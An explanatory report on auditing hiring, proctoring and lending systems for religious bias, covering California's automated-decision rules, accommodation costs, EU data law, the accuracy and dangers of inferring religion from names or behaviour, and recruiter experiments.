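The evidence on beards is stronger. *Beard Segmentation and Recognition Bias (2023)* measured how often face recognition software mistakes two different men for the same man. This rate varied more than tenfold for African-American men and more than 25-fold for white men, depending on the facial hair in the two photographs. Adjusting the matching threshold to the similarity of the facial hair reduced these ratios to 1.8 and 1.3, respectively. These figures cover wrongful matches, but wrongful rejection is the greater concern for a man who grows a beard for religious reasons. The threshold affects both error rates, so an auditor should measure them together.

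Neradi Srikanth, an Uber driver in Hyderabad, India, said that the app's selfie check failed to recognise him after he shaved his head as an offering at the Tirupati temple in February 2021 (Entrackr). Uber replied that it had removed his access for repeatedly violating its guidelines, and that its check allows for changes in hair and beard, according to a post in the AI Incident Database. *MIT Technology Review* later surveyed 150 Uber drivers in India (republished by 1619 Education). Almost half said that selfie problems had locked them out of their accounts. Many suspected a beard, a haircut or a shaved head, but their suspicions do not establish the cause. The magazine removed one driver's story from the article after Uber responded.

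Exam monitoring has produced similar complaints. Shaima Dallali, a Muslim student, had to abandon an exam because she would not remove her hijab, according to Tec de Monterrey. An auditor would need the session's log to tell whether software or a person first raised suspicion. At a bar exam in Massachusetts, a human invigilator passed a note about headwear to a woman in a hijab who already had written permission (Above the Law). Her permission had not reached the person enforcing the rule, and the same can happen when one program stores the approval and another watches the camera. Georgia's public universities promise that religious head coverings will not by themselves count as suspicious (USG eCampus' *Proctored Exams FAQs*). An auditor can check such a promise by recording the same exam session twice, with and without a headscarf, and comparing the flags.

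### California's rules

California's employment regulations link automated screening to religious accommodation. The California Civil Rights Council announced in *Civil Rights Council Secures Approval for Regulations to Protect Against Employment Discrimination* (2025) that the new rules on automated decisions would take effect on 1 October 2025. They apply to employers with at least five employees and to others who make such decisions for them.

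The central provision concerns online applications that screen out, rank or prioritise people by schedule. Under the California Civil Rights Council's *Final Unmodified Text of Proposed Employment Regulations Regarding Automated-Decision Systems* (2025), such a practice is unlawful if it has an adverse impact, unless it is job-related and consistent with business necessity and the technology also lets applicants request an accommodation. A hospital that needs nurses on Saturdays would therefore break the rule if its Saturday screen had an adverse impact and its form offered no way to request an accommodation. Adding that option would not make the screen lawful for a job with only weekday shifts.

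Because the provision depends on adverse impact, it can miss tools that exclude people because of their religious practice. In the earlier example with 1,000 applicants, the tool rejected everyone who kept Saturday as a day of rest and still passed the four-fifths test. California has adopted the 1978 federal guidelines and applies adverse impact to every ground its law protects, including religion, so an employer might cite a similar ratio in its defence. The separate duty to accommodate each individual does not depend on any ratio.

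The rules also bar employers from using questions about availability to find out an applicant's religion, and require them to make clear that nobody need disclose a restriction the law protects. The model question begins "Other than time off for reasons related to your religion", extends the exception to disabilities and medical conditions, and ends "are there any days or times when you are unavailable to work?" Employers can instead use the same opening and ask whether the applicant is available for the proposed schedule.

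If an application form tells applicants to leave out religious observance when they list the days they cannot work, the religious restriction stays out of the data. A Sabbath-keeper with no other commitments can truthfully answer that she has no unavailable days, so a program that ranks applicants by schedule has no reason to rank her lower. But she may still tick Saturday if she reads the question quickly or doubts that the employer means it. An auditor should therefore check how the program treats applicants who disclose a religious restriction when they don't have to.

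Other provisions reach beyond schedules:

- Employers may not require a photograph with an application unless they have a legal defence.
- A system that analyses faces or voices, or measures reaction times, may oblige the employer to offer a religious accommodation.
- An employer that considers work experience must also consider unpaid and volunteer experience. The rule sits in the article on sex discrimination, so a returning missionary may not be able to rely on it, but it is a sensible standard for tools that score career gaps.
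- Employers must keep automated-decision data for four years.

Evidence of bias testing, or the lack of it, is relevant to a discrimination claim, as are the scope, recency and results of the tests and the employer's response to them. In explaining an earlier draft, the California Civil Rights Council's *Proposed Modifications to Employment Regulations Regarding Automated-Decision Systems* noted that vendors often treat the workings of their systems as trade secrets. It cited a Houston school district that could not verify the performance scores a vendor had given its teachers. An employer that has only the vendor's assurance may also be unable to verify a system's results.

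### Five checks

The rules do not prescribe a testing method. The five checks below are based on the legal duties, but a system can fail one without its owner having broken the law.

| Check | Where it comes from | Warning sign |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Can applicants ask before the program rejects them? | California's rule on schedule screens | The rejection arrives before any chance to ask |
| Does asking change the score? | The ban on rejecting someone to avoid accommodating them (*Abercrombie*) | Applications identical except for the request get different scores |
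| Do people who ask fare as well as similar people who do not? | The same ban, and California's ban on retaliation for asking | Fewer interviews, hours or promotions |
| Do all faiths get equally good and quick answers? | The ban on disparate treatment | Comparable requests succeed less often, or take longer, for one faith |
| Can a person override the result? | Undue hardship, which depends on the individual case | A recruiter can read the request but not change the outcome |

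An auditor can easily test the channel for requesting accommodation by inventing an applicant who cannot work on Saturdays. The auditor should also look at unfinished applications, because people who find no way to ask may give up. California counts people as applicants if they can prove that a discriminatory practice deterred them from applying.

To test whether requesting a religious accommodation changes the score, the auditor needs three versions of the same application. In the first the applicant is available on Saturdays, in the second she requests Saturdays off for her religion, and in the third she is unavailable on Saturdays and gives no reason. Suppose the first scores 80 and the third 50. If the religious request also scores 80, the program has not counted the restriction against her. If it scores 50, the request has had no effect, and a person needs to intervene before the score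 is used. If it scores 40, the program is penalising the request itself. A tool built on a language model may score the same application differently each time, so the auditor should run each version many times.

An auditor cannot learn from invented applicants what happens after the screening, for instance when a recruiter sees a request for religious accommodation. To study this, the auditor can pair each real applicant who made such a request with one who did not but who has similar skills and applied for the same job. Suppose there are 60 pairs. In ten, both applicants got an interview, and in 31 neither did. In 14, only the applicant who had not asked got one, and in five, only the applicant who had asked did. Interview rates are then 40% for those who did not ask and 25% for those who did. Only the 19 pairs with different results help to test whether asking made a difference. If it made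 none, a split at least as uneven as 14 to 5 would occur about 6% of the time, so even a gap of 15 points is suggestive rather than conclusive. The auditor should not match the pairs on attendance or length of service, because religious observance can lower both.

When comparing grant rates, an auditor should compare requests of the same kind, because faiths tend to ask for different things. Five short breaks a day and Sundays off place different demands on an employer. Waiting times matter as much as the answers. If an employer eventually grants 90% of requests from both Christians and Muslims, but typically takes four days for Christians and 17 for Muslims, most Muslims will hear back too late for a vacancy that closes after two weeks. The auditor must also count unanswered requests, or the average will leave out the slowest cases.

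To test the override, the auditor asks a recruiter to reverse the rejection of an invented applicant and checks whether the applicant reappears in the ranking. Every override, and every refusal to override, should be recorded with a reason. These records also protect employers. In a lawsuit over prayer breaks at a Colorado meat plant, a judge barred JBS from arguing undue hardship because it had not preserved the relevant evidence (Nagele-Piazza, 2017, *EEOC Religious Accommodation Lawsuit Holds Lessons for Employers*).

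### The cost of a free Saturday

An employer that refuses a request for religious accommodation should be able to say what burden granting it would have imposed. For example, two workplaces might both open every Saturday of the year and divide the Saturday shifts equally among their staff.

| | Large store | Small team |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Staff | 40 | 5 |
| Needed each Saturday | 10 | 4 |
| Saturday shifts a year | 520 | 208 |
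| Saturdays per person | 13 | about 42 |
| Staff excused | 3 | 1 |
| Saturdays per remaining colleague | about 14 | 52 |

If a workplace has N staff, needs R of them each Saturday and excuses k, each of the others works 52R ÷ (N − k) Saturdays a year. Excusing three people in the large store adds about one Saturday a year for each colleague. In the small team, excusing one person means the other four work every Saturday, and a single illness leaves the team short.

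The numbers are evidence of hardship only when converted into costs. Suppose the large store pays volunteers an extra $40 for each of the 39 Saturdays that the three excused workers would have covered. That comes to $1,560 a year, or about 0.1% of a $1.6 million payroll. If the small team hires a temporary worker at $160 a day for the 42 Saturdays, it pays about $6,700, or more than 3% of a $200,000 payroll. The true cost is lower if the excused worker does useful work on another day.

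Under *Groff*, a court would count the extra wages, the cost of the temporary worker, sales lost to understaffing and the expense of replacing colleagues who leave, but not the remaining colleagues' resentment. The jump to 52 Saturdays therefore matters only through its effect on the business. That effect is likely to be large, because few people will work every Saturday of the year for long. The employer would still have to consider temporary cover.

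An employer's duty to accommodate religious practice also depends on its size. An independent shop with five employees is too small for Title VII, though California's law covers it. If the five people work at one branch of a chain, the relevant cost is the cost to the whole chain, which may be able to borrow someone from another branch. Scheduling software makes the cost of an exception easier to check. An auditor, or a manager who says an exception is impossible, can rerun last year's schedule with one person's Saturdays blocked and see how much overtime and how many unfilled shifts result.

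### Fairness to colleagues, and the price of asking

An employee may want Saturdays free to coach his daughter's football team. If a large store excuses a Sabbath-keeper from Saturday shifts but not him, he can object that the employer is ranking people's reasons and that he works more Saturdays because of somebody else's faith. American law openly accepts this difference in treatment, as *EEOC v. Abercrombie & Fitch* made clear. The justification is that an ordinary working week already fits some people's religion, though nobody thinks of this as an exception.

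That reply explains why the Sabbath-keeper should have Saturdays off, but not why Jeff should work them for her. The undue hardship test does little for him, because it protects the business. The employer can meet most of his objection by paying volunteers to take the extra shifts instead of requiring anyone to work them. It can also let everyone trade shifts for any reason. Trading alone is not enough for the Sabbath-keeper, who needs every Saturday off and cannot depend on finding someone to trade with each week.

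Asking for an exception often reveals a person's religion. Someone who asks to stop work before sunset on Fridays may be disclosing it to a recruiter who would not otherwise have known. An employer may therefore receive few requests because few people trust it. California's model question only delays the disclosure, because the employer will learn of the scheduling conflict when it draws up the rota.

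Employers can limit how much people must reveal about their religion. One form can handle religious, disability and medical requests without asking which applies, and staff outside the hiring team can process it and pass on only the hours the person can work. If the change costs the employer little, nobody needs to know the reason. But an employer that never learns the reason cannot compare grant rates across faiths, so an auditor must rely more on invented requests.

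## Recording and inferring a person's religion

An invented request shows how a system reacts to a religious cue, but not how many real Muslims or Sikhs the system turned away. To measure that, an auditor has to know people's religion, either by asking them or by inferring it from something else, such as their names. Most legal systems make asking awkward, and inference produces errors that can hide a real gap between groups or create a false one.

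### Why employers seldom ask

American law does not forbid employers to ask applicants about their religion, but the EEOC tells employers that such questions are generally irrelevant to the job and problematic under federal law unless the job requires a particular faith. Asking the question and then rejecting the applicant also creates evidence against the employer, so most application forms leave it out.

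Rules that require employers to keep demographic data mostly omit religion. California requires employers to keep data on applicants' race, sex and national origin. New York City's Local Law 144, enforced since July 2023, bars employers from using an automated hiring tool unless an independent auditor has tested it within the past year. The auditor calculates selection rates by sex, by race or ethnicity, and by combinations of the two, then divides each rate by the highest. The auditor does not have to calculate rates by religion, so a tool that rejected every Sabbath-keeper could pass. The city's guidance also bars auditors from using inferred demographic data to fill gaps.

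Northern Ireland took the opposite course because of its history of discrimination between Protestants and Catholics. Employers with more than ten staff must record whether each worker comes from the Protestant community, the Roman Catholic community or neither, and report the totals every year. The question is about community background, so an atheist from a Catholic family counts as Catholic, and employers do not record observance. If a worker does not answer, the employer may infer their background from information such as the schools they attended. Disclosing a named person's background is a criminal offence. The system suits a place with two large communities whose children mostly go to separate schools, and would be much harder to run for twelve faiths.

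In the rest of the UK, employers have no such duty, but data protection law expressly lets them hold data on religion to monitor equality of opportunity. Many large employers ask about religion on a voluntary form that the people choosing staff never see.

### What European law allows

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation treats information that reveals religious or philosophical beliefs as *special-category data*, along with information on health, ethnicity and sexual orientation. Organisations may not process it unless an exception applies. The most obvious exception is explicit consent, but it is weak in hiring because applicants may not feel free to refuse. The reasons for restricting this data are partly historical. Dutch population registers recorded residents' religion before the Second World War, the German occupiers used them to find Jews, and about three-quarters of the country's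 Jews did not survive.

The restriction extends to inferred data. In 2022 the EU Court of Justice considered a Lithuanian anti-corruption law that required some officials and heads of publicly funded bodies to publish their partners' names online. The court held that publishing a partner's name counted as processing special-category data, because a reader could work out a person's sexual orientation from it. In a 2023 case about Meta, the court added that the ban applies whether or not the revealed information is correct, and whether or not the company was looking for it. On this reasoning, an auditor whose software labels a Lebanese Catholic "Muslim" has still processed data about religious belief. It is unclear how far this reasoning goes, because almost any surname reveals something about a person to some readers.

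Since February 2025, the AI Act, the EU's 2024 law on artificial intelligence, has banned systems that sort individuals by biometric data, such as their faces, to infer their religious or philosophical beliefs. Software that guesses the faith of job applicants from their photographs would fall under the ban. Software that infers religion from names would not, because names are not biometric data. An exception for labelling lawfully acquired biometric datasets could cover a developer who checks whether a set of photographs is balanced.

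The law has also made some testing easier. The EU's original AI Act let *providers*, the companies that develop systems, process special-category data to find and correct bias in high-risk systems, which include hiring tools. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) moved this permission into a new Article 4a and extended it to *deployers*, the organisations that use a system, and to the providers and deployers of other AI systems. An employer that buys a screening tool can now rely on this permission. The change took effect on 27 July 2026, according to *Rewriting the rules of AI* (Fazlioglu, 2026).

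Under Article 4a, the processing must be "strictly necessary" for detecting and correcting bias. For the newly included organisations, the bias must also be likely to harm health, safety or fundamental rights, or to lead to discrimination that EU law prohibits. Six further conditions apply in all cases.

| Condition in Article 4a | What it means for an audit of religion |
| --- | --- |
| Other data, including synthetic or anonymised data, would not do the job | The employer has to explain why invented applicants are not enough |
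| Technical limits on re-use, and strong security such as pseudonymisation | The answers must not end up in the hiring system |
| Strict, documented control of access | Only authorised people with a duty of confidentiality see the data |
| No transfer to other parties, and no access by them | An outside auditor may have to send her code to the employer instead of receiving the file |
| Deletion once the bias is corrected or the retention period ends | Next year's audit may need fresh answers |
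| A written record of why the processing was strictly necessary | A general wish to be fair will not do |

The first condition is the hardest to meet for religion, because invented applicants are a good way to test a tool. They can show that a tool marks down the word "mosque", but not that it rejects many real Muslims for a reason no tester thought of. An employer could cite this limit to justify collecting real data.

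The European Commission's original proposal required only that the processing be necessary. The Council and the Parliament both insisted on adding "strictly", as the law firm Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* (2026) recounts. The EU's data protection authorities had asked for this in January, along with a narrow scope and robust safeguards, according to the National Law Review. The digital-rights network European Digital Rights (EDRi) still objected, and its *AI Omnibus deal* (2026) argues that bias detection matters but "should not be used to normalise the presence of highly sensitive data" in AI development. EDRi worries that this exemption, combined with others proposed in a parallel reform of data law, will make exceptional uses of such data routine.

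That worry is reasonable, since a company that has built a secure store of religious data for one purpose will find it easier to propose using it for another. But the conditions are strict, and without some exemption an employer who suspected its tool of rejecting Muslims could not lawfully measure the bias. A more practical weakness of Article 4a is that it regulates what an organisation may do with people's answers but does not require anyone to answer. It also does not require the newly included organisations to test for bias. The rest of data protection law still applies under the AI Act's amended text, reproduced in Osborne Clarke's *AI Act Redline Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026).

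### Guessing religion from a name

When nobody has recorded a protected attribute, auditors often use a *proxy*, information that stands in for it. American lenders may not ask most applicants for credit cards or car loans about their race, so regulators have estimated it from surname and address using census tables. *Fairness Under Unawareness* (Chen, Kallus and colleagues, 2018) describes how this method supported a $98 million penalty against a car-loan company. Auditors cannot use the method for religion in the United States, because the census does not ask about religion and so has no data on what share of people called Rahman are Muslim.

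Religion is easier to infer in India, where names are a well-known sign of religion and some surveys record both. Raphael Susewind's program Name2community uses the dictionary approach. It counts how often each part of a name occurs among the members of each religion on a reference list, matching by spelling and sound. It then combines the counts into a whole-name score for each religion and picks the highest. A name missing from the list, or shared between religions, gets no clear answer.

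Chaturvedi and Chaturvedi (2023), in *It's All in the Name*, trained models on the letters in names so that the models could classify names outside the training data. Their data came from a 2006 survey of more than 115,000 rural households in 17 Indian states, in which people reported their own religion. The researchers used 80% of the records for training, 10% for tuning and 10% for testing. Their preferred model splits each name into short runs of letters, gives more weight to runs that are rare across all names, and finds the boundary that best separates Muslim names from the rest.

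Name2community gave a clear answer for only 65% of the 11,543 test names, while the letter-based model classified all of them. The letter-based model found 94% of the Muslims, and 90% of the people it labelled Muslim were Muslim. When Chaturvedi and Chaturvedi added the name of a parent or spouse, these figures rose to 96% and 94%.

The extra name helped more in a second test, on 20,000 heads of household in rural Uttar Pradesh, because about 60% of those records held only a first name. The share of Muslims found rose from 88% to 94%, and the share of Muslim labels that were correct rose from 83% to 94%. For women with a single name, the model had found only 79% of Muslims. This test is weaker evidence, though, because two people assigned the "true" religion by reading the same names, so it mostly measures how well the model's labels match those of human readers. Those readers were right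 about 99% of the time when the researchers checked them against 1,000 people in the survey.

The results are much more uneven when the model has to choose among six religions. The supplement to Chaturvedi and Chaturvedi reports these results for 17,207 people.

| Religion | People tested | Found from one name | Found with a relative's name | Labels that were correct, with a relative's name |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
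| Hindu | 14,540 | 97% | 99% | 98% |
| Muslim | 1,570 | 93% | 96% | 97% |
| Sikh | 551 | 83% | 86% | 84% |
| Christian | 421 | 64% | 69% | 89% |
| Buddhist | 73 | 67% | 71% | 93% |
| Jain | 52 | 42% | 48% | 78% |

Of the 421 Christians, the model labelled 147 as Hindu when given one name and 125 when given two. More data would not fix most of these errors, because many Indian Christians have names indistinguishable from those of Hindus. Converts to Christianity often keep their names, and their children may inherit the surname.

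The model learned to distinguish names by their linguistic origins. Chaturvedi and Chaturvedi found that the letters F, Q and Z made it more likely to classify a name as Muslim, while P and V made it less likely. Muslim names in India derive mainly from Arabic, Persian and Turkish, and classical Arabic has no P or V. Most other names come from Sanskrit or the Dravidian languages of southern India. The method works in rural India because language of origin and religion coincide closely enough there.

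Elsewhere, a person's name can be a misleading guide to their religion. Arab Christians share many first names and surnames with Arab Muslims, and surveys in the early 2000s found that most Arab Americans were Christian. A model trained on Indian names would label many Arab Christians as Muslim. It would probably label Megawati Sukarnoputri, a former president of Indonesia, as non-Muslim because her name is of Sanskrit origin, although she is Muslim. A woman in Manchester who converts to Islam may still have the name Natalie Clarke on her passport. Members of minorities who expect prejudice sometimes change their names, and a name classifier then misses them.

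A name therefore records what somebody's parents, or a husband's ancestors, were called. It is better evidence of affiliation than of belief, and no evidence of observance. A name classifier would give the same label to Nadia, who prays at the mosque every Friday, and Samira, who doubts that God exists. Still, names are good evidence of the religion that a recruiter will *assume* someone has. An auditor who suspects a tool of penalising Muslim-sounding names can learn a lot from a classifier that finds such names, whatever the people who have them believe.

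### Guessing religion from behaviour

Behaviour might be a better guide to religion, because it includes observance. The best-known study, published by Michal Kosinski, David Stillwell and Thore Graepel in 2013, reduced the Facebook "likes" of about 58,000 volunteers to 100 underlying patterns and used them to predict personal traits. It reports 82% accuracy in telling Christians from Muslims, which means that the model correctly ranks a randomly chosen Christian and a randomly chosen Muslim 82% of the time. A rule that labels people one at a time does much worse when one group is small.

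If the model's scores follow bell curves of equal width for Muslims and non-Muslims, and the auditor sets the cut-off so that only 2% of non-Muslims are labelled "Muslim", the model will correctly label only about 22% of Muslims. If 5% of applicants are Muslim, more than six in ten "Muslim" labels will then be wrong.

Phones also record visits to places of worship. The economist Devin Pope used location data from more than two million Americans in 2019 to measure attendance. He found that 73% entered a place of worship at least once that year on its main day of worship, but only 5% went weekly, while about 22% of Americans say in surveys that they do. A single visit is weak evidence of faith, since people also go for weddings. Weekly visits are strong evidence, but an auditor who relied on them would miss most believers. Oeindrila Dube, Joshua Blumenstock and Michael Callen instead measured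 observance in Afghanistan by how far the number of phone calls falls during the sunset prayer. This measure can be used to compare districts or seasons, but it is unreliable for individuals, since a person who makes no call at sunset may be eating dinner.

Lenders and employers can draw the same inferences by accident. In *It's illegal to penalize borrowers for being religious*, the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), the US agency that supervises lenders, warned that a lender may face sanctions under fair-lending law if its credit tool analyses location data and penalises an applicant for regularly attending services. Penalising people for not practising a religion is equally illegal. The location tool was a hypothetical example, and the bureau did not report finding one. Its examiners did find that lenders had sent religious institutions questionnaires about their religious affiliation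 and had refused credit to some that did not reply. The warning is now on an archived page, but the statute it describes, the Equal Credit Opportunity Act, still covers religion.

Language models can infer personal traits from ordinary writing. Robin Staab and colleagues (2023) gave several models the comments of 520 Reddit users and asked for eight traits, including age, income, place of birth and occupation. The best model's first guess was right about 85% of the time. Religion was not among the eight traits, so the figure only suggests how well a model might infer it, and models have improved a great deal since. A person's writing often reveals religion more directly than income, as when someone mentions breaking a fast. Language models also assign religions to people who have given no such hint, and later audits have measured this with invented people.

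### What labelling errors do to the gap

An auditor who uses inferred labels needs to know how the errors affect the result. Two figures matter. The *positive predictive value*, or PPV, is the share of people labelled as members of a faith who really are members. The *negative predictive value*, or NPV, is the share of people labelled as non-members who really are not. If the labelling errors are unrelated to the outcome, then:

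measured gap = true gap × (PPV + NPV − 1)

Errors in labelling religion narrow the measured gap in selection rates between members and non-members. Non-members wrongly labelled as members pull that group's rate towards the non-members' rate, and members labelled as non-members pull the other group's rate towards the members' rate.

Suppose 10,000 people apply for jobs and 5% belong to a minority faith. A hiring tool selects 28% of members and 40% of non-members, a gap of 12 percentage points. The auditor's classifier correctly identifies 80% of members (its *sensitivity*) and 98% of non-members (its *specificity*).

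| | Members | Non-members | All | Selected |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Labelled as members | 400 | 190 | 590 | 188 (31.9%) |
| Labelled as non-members | 100 | 9,310 | 9,410 | 3,752 (39.9%) |

The PPV is 400 ÷ 590, or 67.8%, and the NPV is 9,310 ÷ 9,410, or 98.9%. Their sum minus 1 is 0.667, so the true gap of 12 points is measured as 8. The ratio of selection rates is measured as 0.80 instead of 0.70, which makes a clear failure of the four-fifths rule look borderline.

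How much the gap shrinks depends a lot on how common the faith is. If 1% of people hold the faith, the same classifier's PPV falls to 29% and a gap of 12 points shrinks to about 3.4. In the Facebook example, where 5% hold the faith, the gap would shrink to 4 points. With Chaturvedi and Chaturvedi's two-name model, it would shrink only to about 11 points for Muslims in their survey data.

If the assumption holds, an auditor can correct the measured gap by dividing it by 0.667. She can also use the methods proposed in *Measuring Fairness Under Unawareness of Sensitive Attributes*, which estimate how many members a group contains without deciding who they are. In the simplest version, she takes the share of selected applicants with a positive label (188 of 3,940, or 4.77%), subtracts the 2% that false alarms would produce, and divides by 0.78, the difference between 80% and 2%. Members therefore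 make up 3.55% of those selected, or 140 people. The faith has 500 members among the applicants, so their selection rate is 28%, which matches the true rate. The calculation needs only totals, so the employer need not keep a file that lists named people as Muslims.

### When the errors follow the outcome

The assumption fails in the cases that auditors most want to catch. Suppose the tool penalises the names themselves, selecting 20% of the 590 people whose names the classifier would label and 40% of everybody else. Among real members, 80 of the 400 with recognisable names and 40 of the other 100 are selected, a rate of 24%. Among non-members the rate is 39.6%. The true gap is 15.6 points, but the auditor measures 20. If she then tries to correct this by dividing by 0.667, she reports 30 points, almost twice the true gap.

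The 190 non-members with such names, who might be Arab Christians, suffer as much as the 400 members do. They could also have a claim in Britain, because the law on direct discrimination protects people treated worse for a religion that someone wrongly thinks they have.

Chen and colleagues found a similar problem when the proxy is a neighbourhood. Their examples concern race, but apply equally to a faith whose members live close together. Suppose a rich neighbourhood has 70 people from group A and 30 from group B, and a poor one has 30 from A and 70 from B. A lender approves everyone in the rich neighbourhood and nobody in the poor one, so the approval rates are 70% for A and 30% for B, a gap of 40 points. An auditor who labels everyone by the majority in their neighbourhood finds rates of 100% and 0%, a gap of 100 points. The formula would predict a measured gap of 16 points, but it assumes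 that errors are unrelated to the outcome, and here the lender approved every member of B whom the auditor mislabelled as A.

In a variation, the lender favours group B within each neighbourhood, approving 80% of B and 70% of A in the rich one, and 30% of B and 20% of A in the poor one. A's overall approval rate is still 10 percentage points higher, because a larger share of A lives in the rich neighbourhood. Measured with the auditor's labels, the gap is 46 points.

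Chen and colleagues suggest weighting people instead of labelling them. Each resident of the rich neighbourhood then counts as 0.7 of an A and 0.3 of a B. This gives a gap of exactly 40 points in the original example, but about 18 instead of 10 in the variation. Weighting is accurate only if members of the two groups who have the same proxy value fare alike on average. If a lender treats neighbours differently because of their religion, that condition fails and weighting will make the discrimination look smaller than it is. In real mortgage data, Chen and colleagues found that labelling generally exaggerated racial gaps and weighting tended to understate them.

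### How much an auditor can still establish

Kallus, Mao and Zhou (2019), in *Assessing Algorithmic Fairness with Unobserved Protected Class Using Data Combination*, proved that these problems have no general solution. Suppose an auditor has one dataset with names and decisions and another, such as a survey, with names and religions, but cannot link the two person by person. Unless names perfectly predict religion or the decision, the data are consistent with many different gaps in decisions between religious groups, and collecting more of the same data does not help. The auditor can calculate the range of possible gaps, but any single estimate requires an extra assumption.

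For each kind of name z, let s be the share of people selected and q the share who are members of the faith. The share who are both members and selected must lie between these limits:

max(0, s + q − 1) ≤ share who are both ≤ min(s, q)

In the first example, the tool selected 188 of the 590 people labelled as members. According to the survey, 400 of the 590 are members and 190 are not, so the 188 could all be members or all be non-members. Any number of the 100 missed members among the other 9,410 people could also have been selected. The tool therefore selected between 0 and 288 of the faith's 500 members, and the true gap in selection rates could be anything from 41 percentage points against the faith to 19 in its favour.

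This range is too wide to be useful, even though the classifier behind it was decent. Better proxies narrow it quickly. If the auditor's classifier were as accurate as Chaturvedi and Chaturvedi's is for Muslims with two names, and the tool still selected 28% of Muslims and 40% of others, the range would run from about 6 to 17 points against Muslims. She could then be confident that the gap exists, even if the tool reacts to names, because the limits make no assumption about how the errors arise. Kallus and colleagues found the same contrast in real data on race. Using neighbourhood and income as proxies gave very wide ranges in mortgage lending, while using genetic data gave narrow ones in a study of drug doses.

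The limits assume that names predict religion equally well in both datasets. The Indian survey covered rural households in 2006, and applicants for software jobs in Bengaluru in 2026 are a different population, with more migrants and more mixed marriages. Sampling error also widens the range. The best remedy is a voluntary, confidential survey that asks a few hundred of the applicants their religion. Their answers show how accurate the classifier is for these applicants and whether its errors are correlated with the outcome, provided that those who answer resemble those who don't.

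### When governments use the same inferences

Governments have used the signals described here to pick out believers. In Xinjiang, in north-western China, the police run a data system called the Integrated Joint Operations Platform, and officers send it information through a phone app. Human Rights Watch took the app's code apart with help from a German security firm and published its analysis in 2019. The app lists 36 types of people for officers to pay attention to. They include unofficial imams and people who collect money or materials for mosques "with enthusiasm", as well as people who avoid their neighbours.

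The analysis covered the app, so it could not show how the central platform weighed the information. According to police documents leaked later that year, the platform flagged about 24,400 people in southern Xinjiang in one week of June 2017, and officials sent more than 15,600 of them to "education and training", the official name for the detention camps. Chinese officials called the documents fabrications, but the journalists who published them had several experts check them.

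The Dutch tax authority kept a list of suspected fraudsters until 2020, with data on about 270,000 people, some of whom could not get a payment plan for their debts. In 2022 the Dutch data protection authority fined the tax authority €3.7 million after finding that staff were instructed to judge fraud risk partly by nationality and appearance. A separate review by the accountants PwC found that officials had also treated gifts to mosques as a reason for closer checks. Officials could identify the donors without a classifier because taxpayers had declared the gifts to claim a deduction. Also in 2022, the government admitted institutional racism in the tax authority.

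Names have also been used to infer religion. The Associated Press reported in 2011 that New York City's police reviewed official name changes and ran background checks on people whose old or new names sounded Muslim. Governments can also obtain commercial data. In 2020 the news site Vice reported that US military contractors had bought location data that came partly from a popular Muslim prayer app. In 2024 the Federal Trade Commission, the US consumer protection agency, barred the data broker involved from selling records of visits to sensitive places, including places of worship.

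Chaturvedi and Chaturvedi argue that their tool would give little extra help to people who want to harm Muslims, because landlords, employers and rioters in India can already read religion from a name, and the government has the census. In their view, the benefit of exposing discrimination outweighs the risk. The argument is sound for a single landlord but weaker for anybody with a long list of names. By their measurements, the slowest of their preferred models processes 50,000 names a second, so it could label 25 million households in under ten minutes. The census comparison is also doubtful, since India publishes religion only as totals for districts and their subdivisions. Outside South Asia, a classifier would let many people infer religion from names they could not interpret themselves.

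The danger comes mostly from lists that record named people's religions, and most audits don't need such a list. Matched applications can test for direct discrimination without using any real person's data. A voluntary survey with the names removed can measure gaps between groups of real applicants. An auditor who has to rely on a name classifier can publish group totals and ranges and delete the individual scores the same day. Inferring religion from movements, donations or social media likes is much harder to justify. These signals miss most believers, so they make poor audit data, and they identify the most observant, whom a hostile official would most like to find.

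## Audits of hiring systems

An auditor can use invented applicants to test a hiring tool without knowing any real applicant's religion. Economists and sociologists tested employers this way long before language models read CVs, so their experiments on human recruiters provide a benchmark for these tools.

### How recruiters respond to signs of religion

Many of those experiments cannot separate religion from ethnicity, because a Turkish name suggests both. Devos, Lippens and Baert (2026) varied the two independently in *Religion Versus Religiosity*, a discussion paper from the IZA network of labour economists. They asked 177 recruiters in Belgium each to assess four invented school-leavers for a vacancy in their own organisation. Each profile had a photograph, a Belgian, Polish or Turkish name, and volunteer work at a local community organisation, a Catholic church or a mosque. A candidate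 with a Belgian name could therefore volunteer at a mosque. Some photographs showed a cross pendant, a headscarf or, as a sign of Islam in men, a beard.

The recruiters rated from 0 to 10 how strongly they agreed that the candidate should go through to the next round. Volunteering at a church or mosque lowered the rating by 0.68 points compared with volunteering at a community organisation, with no detectable difference between church and mosque. The crosses, headscarves and beards lowered it by 0.27 points and the foreign names by 0.32, but neither effect was statistically significant. Nadia's CV lists the mosque's youth club, the kind of entry these recruiters marked down. Samira is not observant, so her CV probably has no such entry.

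The recruiters also guessed each candidate's religion, and could answer "I do not know". They gave lower ratings to candidates they took for Christians (by 0.72 points), atheists (0.64) and Muslims (0.48) than to those whose religion they could not guess. The three gaps did not differ significantly, and the one for atheists fell just short of significance. The study randomized only the signals, not the recruiters' guesses. A recruiter who is quick to label people may also judge them more harshly, so these gaps are associations and may not be effects of religion.

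The lack of a difference between Christians and Muslims is also limited evidence of equal treatment. The figures are compatible with a penalty 0.8 points larger for Christians or 0.3 points larger for Muslims. Few profiles carried the strongest Muslim signals. By design, one in nine mentioned a mosque and one in 18 showed a woman in a headscarf, or about 79 and 39 of the 708 ratings.

Even the volunteering result is uncertain. It shrank to 0.31 points and lost statistical significance when Devos and colleagues gave more weight to recruiters whose answers a statistical method scored as more truthful. It was also not significant under one of three corrections for testing several effects at once. But it grew to 0.85 points when they left out the recruiters most inclined to give socially acceptable answers.

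The recruiters did not think religious candidates would be worse workers, and they rated those they took for Christians or Muslims as more honest, agreeable and conscientious than candidates whose religion they could not identify. But they expected colleagues to be less willing to work with somebody who volunteered at a church or mosque. Under *Groff*, an American employer could not cite such reluctance to refuse even a religious accommodation. The researchers did not ask whether recruiters expected these candidates to want time off, so some of the penalty may reflect worries about scheduling.

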